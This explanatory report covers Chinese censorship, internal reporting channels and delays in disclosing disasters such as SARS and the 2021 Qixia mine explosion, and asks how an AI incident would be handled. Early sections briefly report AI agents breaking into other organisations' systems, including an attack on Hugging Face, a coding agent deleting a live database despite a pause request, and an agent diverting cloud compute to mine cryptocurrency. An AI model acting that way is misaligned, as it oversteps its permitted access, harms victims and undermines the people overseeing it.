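# Chinese information control and how a serious AI incident inside China would be handled

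## How news of a disaster travels in China

The Chinese Communist Party controls what newspapers, broadcasters and websites in China may publish about accidents, epidemics and technical failures. It also runs a separate system of confidential reports to inform its officials about events the public may never read about. Both systems are much older than China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry and now apply to it.

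In the summer of 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, admitted that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers. These agents are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human help. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

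Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubted in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that anyone outside the company would hear of the same event at Alibaba or DeepSeek. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law has no general duty of public disclosure either, so the two countries' written rules differ less than one might expect. In the American case, the victim spoke before the developer did, and Colville's greater worry was that neither could be relied on to speak in China.

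### Three kinds of disclosure and their clocks

News of an incident can go to three audiences, not necessarily at the same time. In upward reporting, a firm or local office passes the news to higher levels of the Chinese state. In public disclosure, an official body or a company makes a statement that anyone can read. Foreign notification means telling another government or an international body such as the World Health Organization.

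All three delays can be timed from the moment somebody first knows, such as an engineer reading a log or a doctor with a laboratory result. The upward delay ends when the central government in Beijing has the news, the public delay when a statement appears, and the foreign delay when a Chinese authority informs somebody abroad. Fortune's timeline still did not include the date on which OpenAI's staff first noticed the attack, so the figures here count from the attack's first day. The public delay for Hugging Face was seven days, and OpenAI's own admission took twelve.

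Different levels of government and the public can learn of a disaster at very different times. Beijing may know within hours and say nothing for weeks. A city government may also hide an accident from Beijing, in which case the country's leaders learn about it from the newspaper, as the public does. A law can set a deadline for informing one group without setting any for the others, and the 2025 rules do this if Colville's reading is right.

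A leaked phone video or photographed memo can inform millions of people, but the delay in informing the public is still counted up to the official statement, because nobody responsible has confirmed anything before then. The interval between the leak and the statement matters because it gives the censors time to work.

### Who handles the news

The firm usually knows first. At an AI company, that means the people watching a training run or a test, and their managers. The news may go no further for a while.

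Outside the firm, the nearest authorities are the local Party committee and the local government, which are parallel bodies, with the Party committee senior. Officials in both can send help and decide how much to tell the province and Beijing, knowing that the news may damage their own careers. The responsible ministry depends on the type of disaster. For an epidemic, it is the health ministry. For a computer network failure, the candidates include the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (the police) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

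Those same three bodies also censor. *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), a study for a commission that advises the US Congress, found that no single agency runs the system. The Central Propaganda Department shares the work with the CAC and the two ministries, and their powers overlap. The Party's Central Committee sets the guidelines and passes them down through the lower ranks. Together, the agencies can pressure publishers, block websites and threaten people with detention.

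The CAC is especially relevant to AI incidents because it both controls online content and receives reports of cybersecurity incidents. If it learned that a company's AI agent had broken into a hospital network, it could order platforms to remove every post about the break-in, or it could warn the public. With a full account of the incident, it would be well placed to issue that warning.

Companies do much of the daily deleting without an official order. According to Green and colleagues, the law makes internet providers and website owners liable for what appears on their services, so they police themselves, often with their own moderation systems or hired contractors. Secrecy prevents a proper count of these deletions, and the finding rests on material that the Party has published. Self-policing means a post about an accident can vanish before any official has seen it.

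The system is also less consistent than its reputation suggests. Local offices duplicate one another's work, and some of their duties are unfunded. Party guidance prefers "positive propaganda" and treats deletion as a last resort, but local officials often delete content anyway. The Party also tolerates some discussion of local corruption and mismanagement, but restricts criticism of senior leaders and one-party rule much more strictly. It could therefore allow discussion of an AI failure caused by a careless start-up in one city, but probably not of one that raised doubts about national AI policy.

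### Reports that only officials read

The Party censors newspapers but still needs to know what is going on, so it uses confidential bulletins known as *neican*, or internal reference, written by journalists, academics and officials. AP's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, published in 2022, gives the fullest account of how they work now. Newspapers, think tanks and universities each have a channel to local or provincial officials, while a few outlets, including the official news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, write directly for the country's rulers. The bulletins cover subjects that reporters elsewhere would publish openly, such as strikes, corruption and industrial accidents. The state classifies them as secrets.

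More secret material goes to fewer people. According to The China Story, the serial *Internal Reference* originally went only to members of the Central Committee and the provincial standing committees, and top-secret material generally goes to the Politburo and the provincial Party secretaries.

An ordinary report goes from county to city to province, and officials at each level can soften or withhold it. Internal reports are valuable because they bypass these levels. Yang and Jia (2023) explain that this is why people call them the "express route to the heavenly court". A Xinhua correspondent can use one to tell Beijing about an accident that the provincial governor would rather keep quiet.

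What Chinese officials are told about a disaster can differ greatly from what the public is told. In the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan, Xinhua reporter Liao Jun assured her readers that the disease did not pass from person to person. AP found that she also warned senior officials, in a confidential report, that a mysterious and dangerous disease had appeared.

The internal reporting channel also fails. Officials in Shanxi province once gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover up a mine accident that had killed 38 people. Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption has since reduced that sort of bribery, but the dozen academics, businesspeople and state journalists whom AP interviewed said that writers had also grown more afraid of contradicting the Party line, even in secret reports. A Xinhua journalist whose reports had helped bring down a senior executive at a state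 company could no longer publish. Internal reports also now draw heavily on online posts, which censors have already filtered. AP noted that outsiders cannot tell how much this has harmed decisions at the top. Its dozen interviews, some of them anonymous, can establish that the writers feel pressure, but not much about what Xi reads.

An AI failure would be hard to report through this channel. A reporter can drive to a mine and talk to the miners' families, but a fault inside a company's servers may be visible only to a few employees and to the victim, if there is one.

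### How a censorship directive works

A censorship directive is an unpublished instruction to media or platforms on what to delete, play down or print. Most of what outsiders know about directives comes from leaks, chiefly through China Digital Times, a California website that collects and translates them. It had published hundreds by 2021 (VOA, 2021).

After a flood in Beijing in July 2012, the Propaganda Department told the media to cut the volume of reporting, keep it positive and run no critical reports or commentary, according to a text published by China Digital Times (2012). After the floods in Henan province in July 2021, the instruction was to "shift the focus of reporting to post-disaster recovery". Both orders steered coverage away from the question of who was to blame, without denying that there had been a flood.

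Other directives restrict the media to Xinhua's copy on an event. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, analysed more than 300 central directives in *With a Constant Stream of Media Directives, China's Leaders Micromanage the News* and found 74 that did this, somewhat under a quarter. A typical one, from January 2013, barred the media from independently investigating or commenting on the beating of fire service recruits in Inner Mongolia. Under such an order, other outlets may print nothing about the event until Xinhua publishes.

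Censors can also bury a story without deleting it. The Diplomat's *The News China Didn't Want Reported in 2017* (2018) describes orders for websites to move news of abuse at a Shanghai daycare centre off their front pages and past the third page. The reports stayed online, but few readers would find them, and since nobody's post had disappeared, fewer would be angry.

The best inside view of China's censorship system comes from files from the CAC's offices in the eastern city of Hangzhou. A hacker group passed on more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other files, which ProPublica and the *New York Times* used for a joint investigation in December 2020, *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus*. Zhong, Mozur and colleagues found that in the first week of January 2020 the CAC had told news sites to use only material the government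 had published and to draw no parallel with SARS, the epidemic that began in China in 2002. In early February Xi led a meeting that called for tighter management of digital media. CAC offices across the country then acted on that call, and the one in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, issued its own directive, which shows that local offices can add detail to an instruction from the top.

Officials sometimes give directives orally, and the journalists who leak them write down what they remember. China Digital Times (2013) warns that the wording may therefore be inexact, and that a date may be that of the leak rather than the order. It checks the leaked texts against official media reports to see whether outlets obeyed. *Minitrue Diary, February 6, 2020* notes that some orders come from local authorities or go to only one sector. A directive from one province is therefore weak evidence of national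 policy. Freedom House judged the site's collection hard to authenticate but generally credible, because coverage often shifts in the way the directives demand. The reporters on the Hangzhou files independently verified many of the documents.

### AI incidents and near misses

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted body, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and other Chinese firms. One of the study's cases is from July 2025,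 when an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database even though the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. One example involved ROME, an AI agent with links to Alibaba. Its developers said that it had connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that security systems detected and stopped it, and that there was no sign it had established itself on the outside machine. Strictly, the diverted computing power could count as a small loss of property, which would make the event an incident. Because the distinction is not sharp, a company that would rather not report a failure has some room to choose which to call it.

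Near misses are the easiest events to keep quiet because there is no victim to complain. China lacks a good way to collect reports of them, though most countries are little better. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined 24 countries and found that six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### The missing cases

The history of Chinese disasters is the best available evidence on how officials would treat an AI incident, but it is incomplete because historians can't study any disaster that was concealed completely.

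Known cases cannot show how often accidents are concealed, and an average delay calculated from them leaves out the longest delays, those of accidents that never become public. Suppose two countries each have 100 serious accidents in a decade. In the first, all 100 become public, on average ten days late. In the second, only 20 become public, also ten days late on average, and the other 80 stay hidden for good. The average delay calculated from published cases would be ten days for both countries.

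A smaller bias runs in the opposite direction. Journalists and scholars write about scandals and tend to overlook accidents that a local office reported promptly and handled well, so the famous cases probably make routine reporting look worse than it is.

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, logged about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh caution that these records come from media reports, so a rise in them does not necessarily mean a rise in actual events. The distortion is presumably larger where the press works under directives.

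Reuters reporters examined more than 200 documents, spoke to a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry, and found no evidence that a Chinese AI agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own. That finding is consistent with either no escape or one that was kept secret. Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told them that incidents "might not be publicly reported".

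The older disasters show who held the news back, at which step, and what finally forced it into the open, but they are less useful for estimating how often this happens. They also tend to be events that are hard to hide because they leave bodies, smoke or a polluted river that crosses a border. A failure inside a company's servers may leave none of these, so the delay in news of an explosion is more likely to understate than overstate the delay for an AI incident.

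## SARS, 2002–2004: concealment, exposure and a new reporting network

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349 in 2002 and 2003. Officials in Guangdong province, in the far south, hid an outbreak from the public for about two months, and Beijing's city government then hid another from the country's leaders. Yanzhong Huang gives a detailed account of both cover-ups in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

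### Guangdong, November 2002 to February 2003

The first known patient fell ill in Foshan on 16 November 2002. By mid-December the "strange disease" had alarmed local health workers, and on 2 January experts visiting Heyuan concluded that a virus was causing it. The Ministry of Health in Beijing knew of the outbreak by 20 January at the latest, when its first team reached Guangzhou, the provincial capital.

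Experts from the ministry and the province sent a report on their joint investigation to the provincial health bureau on 27 January. *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (Peterson, 2008), a chronology based on a US government audit, gives the date as 23 January. The report was top secret, so only the province's most senior health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, where most staff were away for the Chinese New Year. Because of the secrecy marking, Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the disease with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong. Those who could read the report would not have learned from it that the disease was highly contagious.

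The public learned of the outbreak from a text message about a "fatal flu" in Guangzhou, which people in the city began forwarding on 8 February. According to Peterson's chronology, they forwarded it more than 125 million times in three days. Local media carried an official notice about the disease on 10 February. Health officials held a press conference the next day and reported 305 cases, while the city government announced that the illness was "comprehensively" under control. When some newspapers began to question the official response, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage again on 23 February.

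A Canadian system that scans the world's news picked up Chinese reports of infections in Guangdong on 27 November, but its analysts translated only some of the headlines. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked China's health ministry about outbreaks twice in December, and the ministry replied that the pattern was normal for seasonal flu. On 10 February WHO's Beijing office received an e-mail about more than 100 deaths in Guangdong and asked again. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) dates the first official report to 11 February. Yanzhong Huang says the ministry informed WHO around 7 February, so it is unclear whether the ministry volunteered the news or only confirmed what WHO had already heard.

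On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel. He infected other guests and visitors, and the disease spread from them to hospitals in Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Chinese officials prevented WHO's February team from investigating, and a second team had to wait until 2 April for permission to enter Guangdong. In late March the ministry raised the Chinese count from 305 cases to 792. CIDRAP's *Chinese pneumonia outbreak linked to SARS* noted that WHO's global total had until then left out the Chinese outbreak.

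### Beijing, March and April 2003

SARS had reached Beijing by 1 March, as the mayor admitted six weeks later. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, was about to meet there to install a new government. The city authorities hid the scale of the epidemic from the public and the Party's central leadership. The army ran its own health system, which included 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals. These hospitals had admitted many SARS patients and withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a cabinet meeting that relied on the ministry's briefing and declared SARS under effective control.

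The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, then assured reporters that China was safe. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at the army's No. 301 hospital in Beijing, e-mailed two television stations and accused Zhang of lying. Neither station followed up, but the American magazine Time published the story on its website on 9 April. Jiang also said that the army's hospitals had briefed their medical staff about SARS in early March and told them to keep quiet to avoid disturbing the congress.

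WHO experts visited two military hospitals on 15 April. Officials gave them data on new cases but told them not to release the details, PBS (2003) reported, and almost all information about the military was a state secret. The team called Jiang's allegations "very credible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS*. The deception extended to civilian hospitals. While WHO experts inspected the China-Japan Friendship Hospital, ambulances drove 31 infected employees of the hospital around the city, Time reported.

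On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, warned officials against covering up cases. Three days later the leadership dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. The authorities also admitted to hundreds more cases in Beijing than they had reported, according to *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*, an article in WHO's *Bulletin*. Provinces now had to report each day's cases by noon the next day. The central government sent inspectors to 26 provinces to look for unreported cases, and by the end of May it had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials.

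Some commentators compared the crisis to the Chernobyl nuclear accident and expected it to transform Chinese politics. Saich (2005) used the question as his title, *Is SARS China's Chernobyl or Much Ado About Nothing?* Fewsmith, writing in *China's Response to SARS* about a month after the disease became a political crisis, expected a significant but slow effect. The new candour had limits. Yanzhong Huang found that when senior leaders demanded fewer SARS cases, the statistics fell.

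### How long each audience waited

The delays below start in mid-December 2002 for Guangdong, when health workers first noticed the disease, and on 1 March 2003 for Beijing. The Beijing column measures the delay until the first reasonably full figures, because the ministry had already acknowledged on 27 March that the disease had reached the capital.

| Who learned | Guangdong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
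| Central government | about 5 weeks (20 January) | about 6 weeks (mid-April) |
| Public | about 8 weeks (11 February) | about 7 weeks (20 April) |
| WHO | about 8 weeks (7 or 11 February) | about 6 weeks (15 April) |

Mid-December is early to start counting the delay, because a few unusual pneumonias are easy to miss in flu season. After the experts' finding of 2 January, the ministry waited at most 18 days to be told and the public waited 40.

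The ministry knew about the Guangdong outbreak for at least three weeks without telling the public. The central government was itself deceived for much of the Beijing outbreak, and it published the figures within days of getting them.

### Why officials kept quiet

Chinese law treated any infectious disease as a state secret until the ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. Provinces needed the ministry's authorisation to announce an epidemic. Local officials also had no duty to report SARS, because it was a new disease and not on the list of those they had to report. But the secrecy rules had not changed when officials did speak, on 11 February and 20 April, so the rules cannot explain the timing.

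The political calendar explains more of the concealment. New Party leaders had taken over in November 2002, and the congress in March was to complete the succession. Guangdong's second news blackout lasted through the run-up to the congress, and the order Jiang described was meant to protect the meeting. But the calendar does not fully explain the concealment, because Guangdong's silence began in December and Beijing kept hiding cases after the congress ended.

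The split between civilian and military hospitals made it easier for Beijing to conceal SARS patients. The Ministry of Health's 1991 implementing rules for the infectious disease law (*中华人民共和国传染病防治法实施办法*) had left disease control in the army to the army's own health authority. Guangdong had the same split, but the Los Angeles Times reported that officials there included military hospital cases in their statistics, so someone in Beijing still had to choose to hide the patients.

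Fear of economic loss is most plausible as a motive in Guangdong. Yanzhong Huang cites press reports that the provincial government considered the effect on the local economy when it decided whether to publicise the outbreak. He also writes that officials at every level distorted their reports because a mishap on their territory could keep them from being promoted. That motive fits both places and seems the best general explanation, with the secrecy law giving officials a ready excuse and the congress giving them a reason to wait.

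At first, some of the delay came from genuine ignorance. On 18 February the chief virologist at the national disease control centre blamed chlamydia, a type of bacterium, after examining only two samples. According to Peterson, army researchers suspected a coronavirus by 20 February but thought their data were too weak to challenge the virologist. They confirmed their theory on 21 March, and the army passed the finding to the ministry, which did not announce it. In April the ministry reprimanded two other researchers for mentioning the coronavirus to the press.

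### The direct reporting network

Before SARS, case numbers passed slowly from county to city to province to Beijing. According to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*, this took 30 to 40 days in the decades when offices mailed their monthly totals. Some areas used computers from the mid-1980s, but the data still passed through every level.

The direct reporting network, in use since 2004, lets hospitals report infectious diseases online straight to the national disease control centre. The Ministry of Health's *突发公共卫生事件与传染病疫情监测信息报告管理办法* (2006), the amended version of reporting rules from November 2003, sets out the procedure. The doctor who first diagnoses a listed disease fills in a report card at once, and a designated member of the hospital's staff then enters it in the system.

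The deadline depends on the disease:

- The hospital has two hours for Class A diseases (plague and cholera) and for the most dangerous Class B diseases, which include SARS, pulmonary anthrax and bird flu in humans. The two-hour limit also covers outbreaks of unexplained disease.
- It has 24 hours for other Class B and Class C diseases, such as measles and seasonal flu.

If a case is urgent, a clinic without an internet connection must phone or fax the county disease control centre within two hours. The centre then has two hours from receiving the clinic's case report card to enter the case online.

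The national centre, which once received only totals, can now see each patient's age, sex, occupation and location. Each lower centre can see the entries from its own territory (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017, *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*). A mayor or provincial governor therefore cannot hold back a routine case before it reaches the national system. The rules also closed part of the gap in military reporting. Army hospitals must report civilian patients to the local disease control centre, and the army's health authority reports soldiers' cases directly to the ministry.

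Local officials kept a role in reporting larger events. When a hospital reports a suspected public health emergency, a designated local agency has to check the online entry before it goes into the national database. The local health department then investigates. If it confirms the emergency, it has two hours to tell the local government and the health department one level up. Officials can therefore still interfere in the cases where they have most to lose, although under the rules those who conceal or delay a report face demotion, dismissal or prosecution.

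The network could get a report to Beijing in two hours, but it did little to inform the public, WHO or foreign governments. Only the ministry, or a province it has authorised, may publish news of an epidemic, and the rules leave notification of WHO and foreign governments to separate arrangements.

*Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* puts the network's cost at 250 million yuan from the central government and 480 million from local governments. In *Beyond pilotitis*, Fei Huang, Blaschke and Lucas (2017) give a roughly matching figure of US$100 million for equipment, software, programmers and training. By the end of 2010, about 68,000 health facilities were using the network, including 97% of hospitals at county level and above, and sending about 25,000 reports a day.

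### Pneumonia of unknown cause

A list of known diseases cannot cover a new one, so in 2004 China set up a separate procedure for patients whose pneumonia has no clear cause. To qualify, a patient must have a fever of at least 38°C, a chest image consistent with pneumonia, a normal or low white blood cell count early in the illness, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics.

Here the direct route became a series of approvals. The doctor told a supervisor, who might take the case to the department's director, who might refer it to a committee of the hospital's specialists. The hospital entered the case only after these steps, and each entry automatically sent a text message to the county disease control centre. *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China* (Xiang, Havers and colleagues, 2013) reports that expert committees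 at county, city and provincial level then had to examine the case before the national centre joined the response. If they ruled out SARS and the H5N1 strain of bird flu, the investigation of a single case ended. If the provincial experts could not explain a cluster of linked cases, the province sent samples to the national centre.

Doctors rarely used the procedure. They reported 1,016 cases nationwide in just over nine years, although a study of six hospitals had found 442 patients in one year who met the definition. Reporting a patient brought extra work, and 76% of the reported cases never received a clear diagnosis. When a new bird flu strain, H7N9, appeared in spring 2013, the health authorities let doctors bypass the expert committees, and 1,118 reports arrived in five weeks. The surge soon strained the laboratories and investigators, and the authorities brought the committees back.

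In 2016 researchers tested the procedure at two hospitals in Anhui province. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) identified 335 patients who met the definition, and the hospitals had reported none of them to the national system. In three-quarters of the interviews about these patients, the doctor had never heard of the procedure. One case passed every stage inside the hospital and reached the local disease control centre, but went no further after influenza tests came back negative.

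These failures happened in ordinary months with no outbreak to hide, and political fear played no visible part in them. The researchers also estimated that full reporting would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year, far more than the laboratories could test. The procedure was still in place when unexplained pneumonia appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019.

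## Hidden accident deaths and the one-hour rule, 2004–2022

The direct reporting network let Beijing see routine disease cases for itself, but to reach Beijing, news of a mine explosion or factory fire still has to pass from the firm through each level of local government.

### When hiding pays

Local officials in China answer to the level of government above them, which appoints them and scores them against targets in areas such as growth, public order and safety. Some targets carry a veto, meaning that an official who misses one loses his chance of promotion however well he did on the others. A bad accident can trigger this veto. ABC 17 News noted in a report on a flood in the city of Zhengzhou that the system frequently punishes local officials for high-profile disasters.

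A firm has reason to keep an accident quiet, since it may bring a fine and a halt in production. The local government depends on the same firm for taxes and jobs, so it may want silence too. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes "economic censorship", in which state-owned or big private companies press the state to suppress negative reports.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mayor who reports a fatal accident loses 30 points from his career prospects. If he hides it and nobody finds out, he loses nothing. If his superiors find out, he loses 30 points for the accident and 90 for the lie, or 120 in all. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, he loses an average of 12 points by hiding the accident, which is less than the 30 he would lose by reporting it, so he hides it.

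| Case | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | 30 | 10% of 120 = 12 | Hide |
| Chance of exposure rises to 40% | 30 | 40% of 120 = 48 | Report |
| Chance stays at 10%, penalty for the lie rises from 90 to 370 | 30 | 10% of 400 = 40 | Report |
| Chance is 40%, penalty for the accident itself rises from 30 to 90 | 90 | 40% of 180 = 72 | Hide |

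An official gains by hiding an accident whenever the chance of exposure is below A/(A + H), where A is the official's loss from a known accident and H is the extra penalty for hiding it. In the first case, that threshold is 30/120, or 25%. As the last row shows, if Beijing punishes accidents more harshly without catching or punishing more liars, as it does with a veto on promotion, it gives officials a stronger reason to lie.

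This calculation leaves out the victims, whom a decent mayor would consider. It also assumes he knows the odds, but officials have to guess them in the first hours of an emergency.

### Death ceilings

In 2004 the central government began setting each province yearly limits on accidental deaths, with separate limits for different kinds of accident. Exceeding one of these "death ceilings" hurt officials' chances of promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the ceilings with the deaths that provinces reported, in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). In every category of accident, the number of reported totals dropped sharply just above the ceiling. Honest counts should have landed just above a ceiling about as often as just below it.

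The break is good evidence that somebody adjusted the numbers. Accidents are too random for inspections alone to stop a total just short of the limit, although a province close to its limit might have produced some of the pattern honestly by closing dangerous mines in December. The break doesn't show how many deaths officials hid, at which level they hid them, or whether they lied or used the reporting rules to keep the count down. Accident rules issued in 2007, for example, require changes in the toll to be reported for only 30 days, or seven for road accidents and fires, so a victim who dies on the 31st day may legally stay out of the count.

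Some provinces also tied city officials' promotions to safety, under the slogan "no safety, no promotion". Reported deaths fell further in those provinces, which could mean safer workplaces, more concealment or both. Safety probably improved a good deal nationally. Caixin Global's *Local Officials Detained Over Cover-Up of Mine Explosion That Killed 10* (2021) gives 6,995 coal mining accident deaths for 2002 and 316 for 2019. Concealment alone could hardly explain a 95% fall, though the ceilings are a reason to distrust the exact figures.

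### Pollution readings before and after automation

Air pollution allows a more direct test, because machines later took over the reporting. Cities used to report their own numbers of "blue sky days", and earlier research found readings bunched suspiciously at the cutoff for a blue day. The national network that followed had about 1,500 automated stations in 367 cities, built between 2013 and 2015, according to slides from a 2026 discussion of *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a newer study of pollution control.

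*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution readings that cities reported just before and just after their monitoring became automatic. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% at once and stayed up. Cities switched on different days, so a change in the weather or in national policy is unlikely to explain the rise. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

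In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, so residents had evidently been relying on the old figures. Old equipment may have read low in some places without anyone cheating, but carelessness would more likely have produced errors in both directions.

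The improvement may not be permanent. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* traces renewed under-reporting to collusive ties that formed through procurement after a later reform. Automated monitoring also works only for harms that a sensor can measure and report to Beijing without local help, which excludes miners' deaths. It could in principle use an AI agent's logs, but only if the company gave the regulator direct access.

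### The 2007 regulation

For accidents, the central government relied on deadlines. The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) forbid anyone to delay, omit, falsify or conceal a report. Staff at the scene must tell the head of the firm immediately, and he has one hour to tell the safety regulators of the county or a higher level. Each level then has two hours to inform the next. The regulation makes the toll decide how far the news must go and who investigates:

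| Deaths | News must reach | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | City | County government |
| 3–9 | Province | City government |
| 10–29 | Central government | Provincial government |
| 30 or more | Central government | State Council, or a body it authorises |

Serious injuries and financial losses can also move an accident up the scale, and a direct loss of 100 million yuan puts it in the top grade even if nobody dies.

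The firm has one hour to report an accident, and the county, city and province each have two hours to pass the report up. The national regulator should therefore hear of an accident with ten deaths within seven hours of the manager hearing of it, and must then inform the State Council at once. Regulators may skip a level when necessary, and the implementing rules require a firm to tell the province directly, also within an hour, once an accident reaches the second grade. In the top two grades, the firm may report straight to the national regulator.

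The accident grades give officials an incentive to underreport deaths. A city government investigates an accident on its own territory if nine people die, but the province investigates if ten die. Higher governments may take over any inquiry, but they first need a reason to doubt the local count.

The regulation sets no deadline for telling the public that an accident has happened. Investigators have 60 days to finish their report and can get 60 more. For the most serious accidents, the government in charge then has 30 days to approve it, with a possible extension of 30 more. Six months can therefore legally pass before there are approved findings to publish. Members of the inquiry may not release information without their leader's permission, and the duty to publish the outcome does not cover matters that are secret by law. The statute above the regulation, which China Daily published in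 English as *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (2021), requires disclosure of the investigation report "in a timely manner".

The one-hour rule does not cover pollution, nuclear facilities or defence research, and cybersecurity incidents have had their own deadlines since 2025. The rule is still used for ordinary accidents. The Huainan Emergency Management Bureau's *凤台安徽舜泰天成爆破工程有限公司“4·3”一般爆炸事故调查报告* cites it as a legal basis for the inquiry into a blast that killed one person in April 2026.

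In 2011 the State Administration of Work Safety set a fine of 2 million yuan for a firm that concealed an accident or lied about it. The fine rose to 3 million if the firm also held up the rescue, made the accident worse or affected the investigation, and to 5 million in the worst cases. Under the 2007 regulation, a firm that caused an accident with one or two deaths faced a fine of at most 200,000 yuan. With just these fines in the formula, hiding such an accident saved the firm money only if the chance of exposure was below about 9%. For an accident with 10 to 29 deaths, the ordinary fine went up to 2 million yuan, and the threshold rose to as much as 50%. The basic fine for concealment therefore deterred firms from hiding small accidents more than large ones, at least before counting lost production, compensation and prison.

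Firms hid small accidents anyway. A rockfall at the Shenjiayao gold mine in Henan killed one worker on 23 July 2023, and the company kept the death secret for two months, presumably because it thought it was very unlikely to be caught. The authorities confirmed the death only after a tip-off, which the city's safety office passed to the district on 27 September, according to the Shanzhou District Government's *三门峡市陕州区申家窑金矿“7·23”片帮冒顶事故调查报告* (2023).

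### The Qixia gold mine, January 2021

At 1.13 p.m. on 10 January 2021, explosives blew up in the shaft of the Hushan gold mine in Qixia, a county-level city in Shandong province, and trapped 22 miners. Slag from gas cutting at the surface had fallen down the shaft and set fire to the packaging of explosives that the operators had illegally stored there. According to the provincial inquiry's timeline, as reported by Caixin Global, senior staff of the mining company and its partners reached the site within minutes but did not tell the city government, which heard of the explosion from a villager at about 7 p.m.

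Qixia's Party secretary, Yao Xiuxia, and its mayor, Zhu Tao, went to the mine soon afterwards. They decided not to inform Yantai, the larger city that administers Qixia, because they thought there was "quite a high chance" of an early rescue. Under the two-hour rule, Yantai should have known by about 9 p.m. Yantai's emergency officials learned of the explosion through unspecified "other channels" at 6.46 p.m. the next day and asked Qixia about it. Yao and Zhu confirmed it just over an hour later.

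Yantai, the larger city, had confirmation nearly 31 hours after the blast. Under the seven-hour reporting ladder, the news should have reached Beijing the evening before. Yantai's information office issued a short public notice within about four hours of the confirmation, just before midnight on 11 January. By then about 35 hours had passed since the blast. On 12 January officials told a press conference that the companies had quickly organised a rescue, when in fact the companies and the smaller city had stalled for more than a day.

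An early official account also made the city's leaders look less informed than they were. China Daily's *Shandong city officials removed after late reporting of mine explosion* reported that news of the blast took 30 hours to reach Qixia's emergency department, but the inquiry later found that the Party secretary and mayor had known since the first evening.

Rescuers brought out 11 miners alive after two weeks. Ten died, and one was still missing when the inquiry published its findings on 23 February. The inquiry held 45 people responsible. According to Sixth Tone's *Mayor, Party Secretary Detained Over Shandong Mine Explosion*, these included 28 public servants who received demerits for poor supervision. The province had dismissed Yao and Zhu within five days of the accident, and police detained them in February.

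The two officials' reasoning fits the calculation, but they were betting that the accident would prove less serious as well as that it would stay secret. If the miners had come up alive that night, there would have been much less to report. An official who thinks the damage may still shrink has a reason to wait a few hours, and once he has waited, he also has his own delay to hide.

### The Zhengzhou flood, July 2021

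Six months later the concealment was on a larger scale. On 20 July a weather station in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, recorded 624 millimetres of rain, nearly a normal year's worth. Floodwater filled a subway tunnel, a road tunnel and villages around the city. Officials could not hide a flood that affected millions of people, but they could still understate the number of dead.

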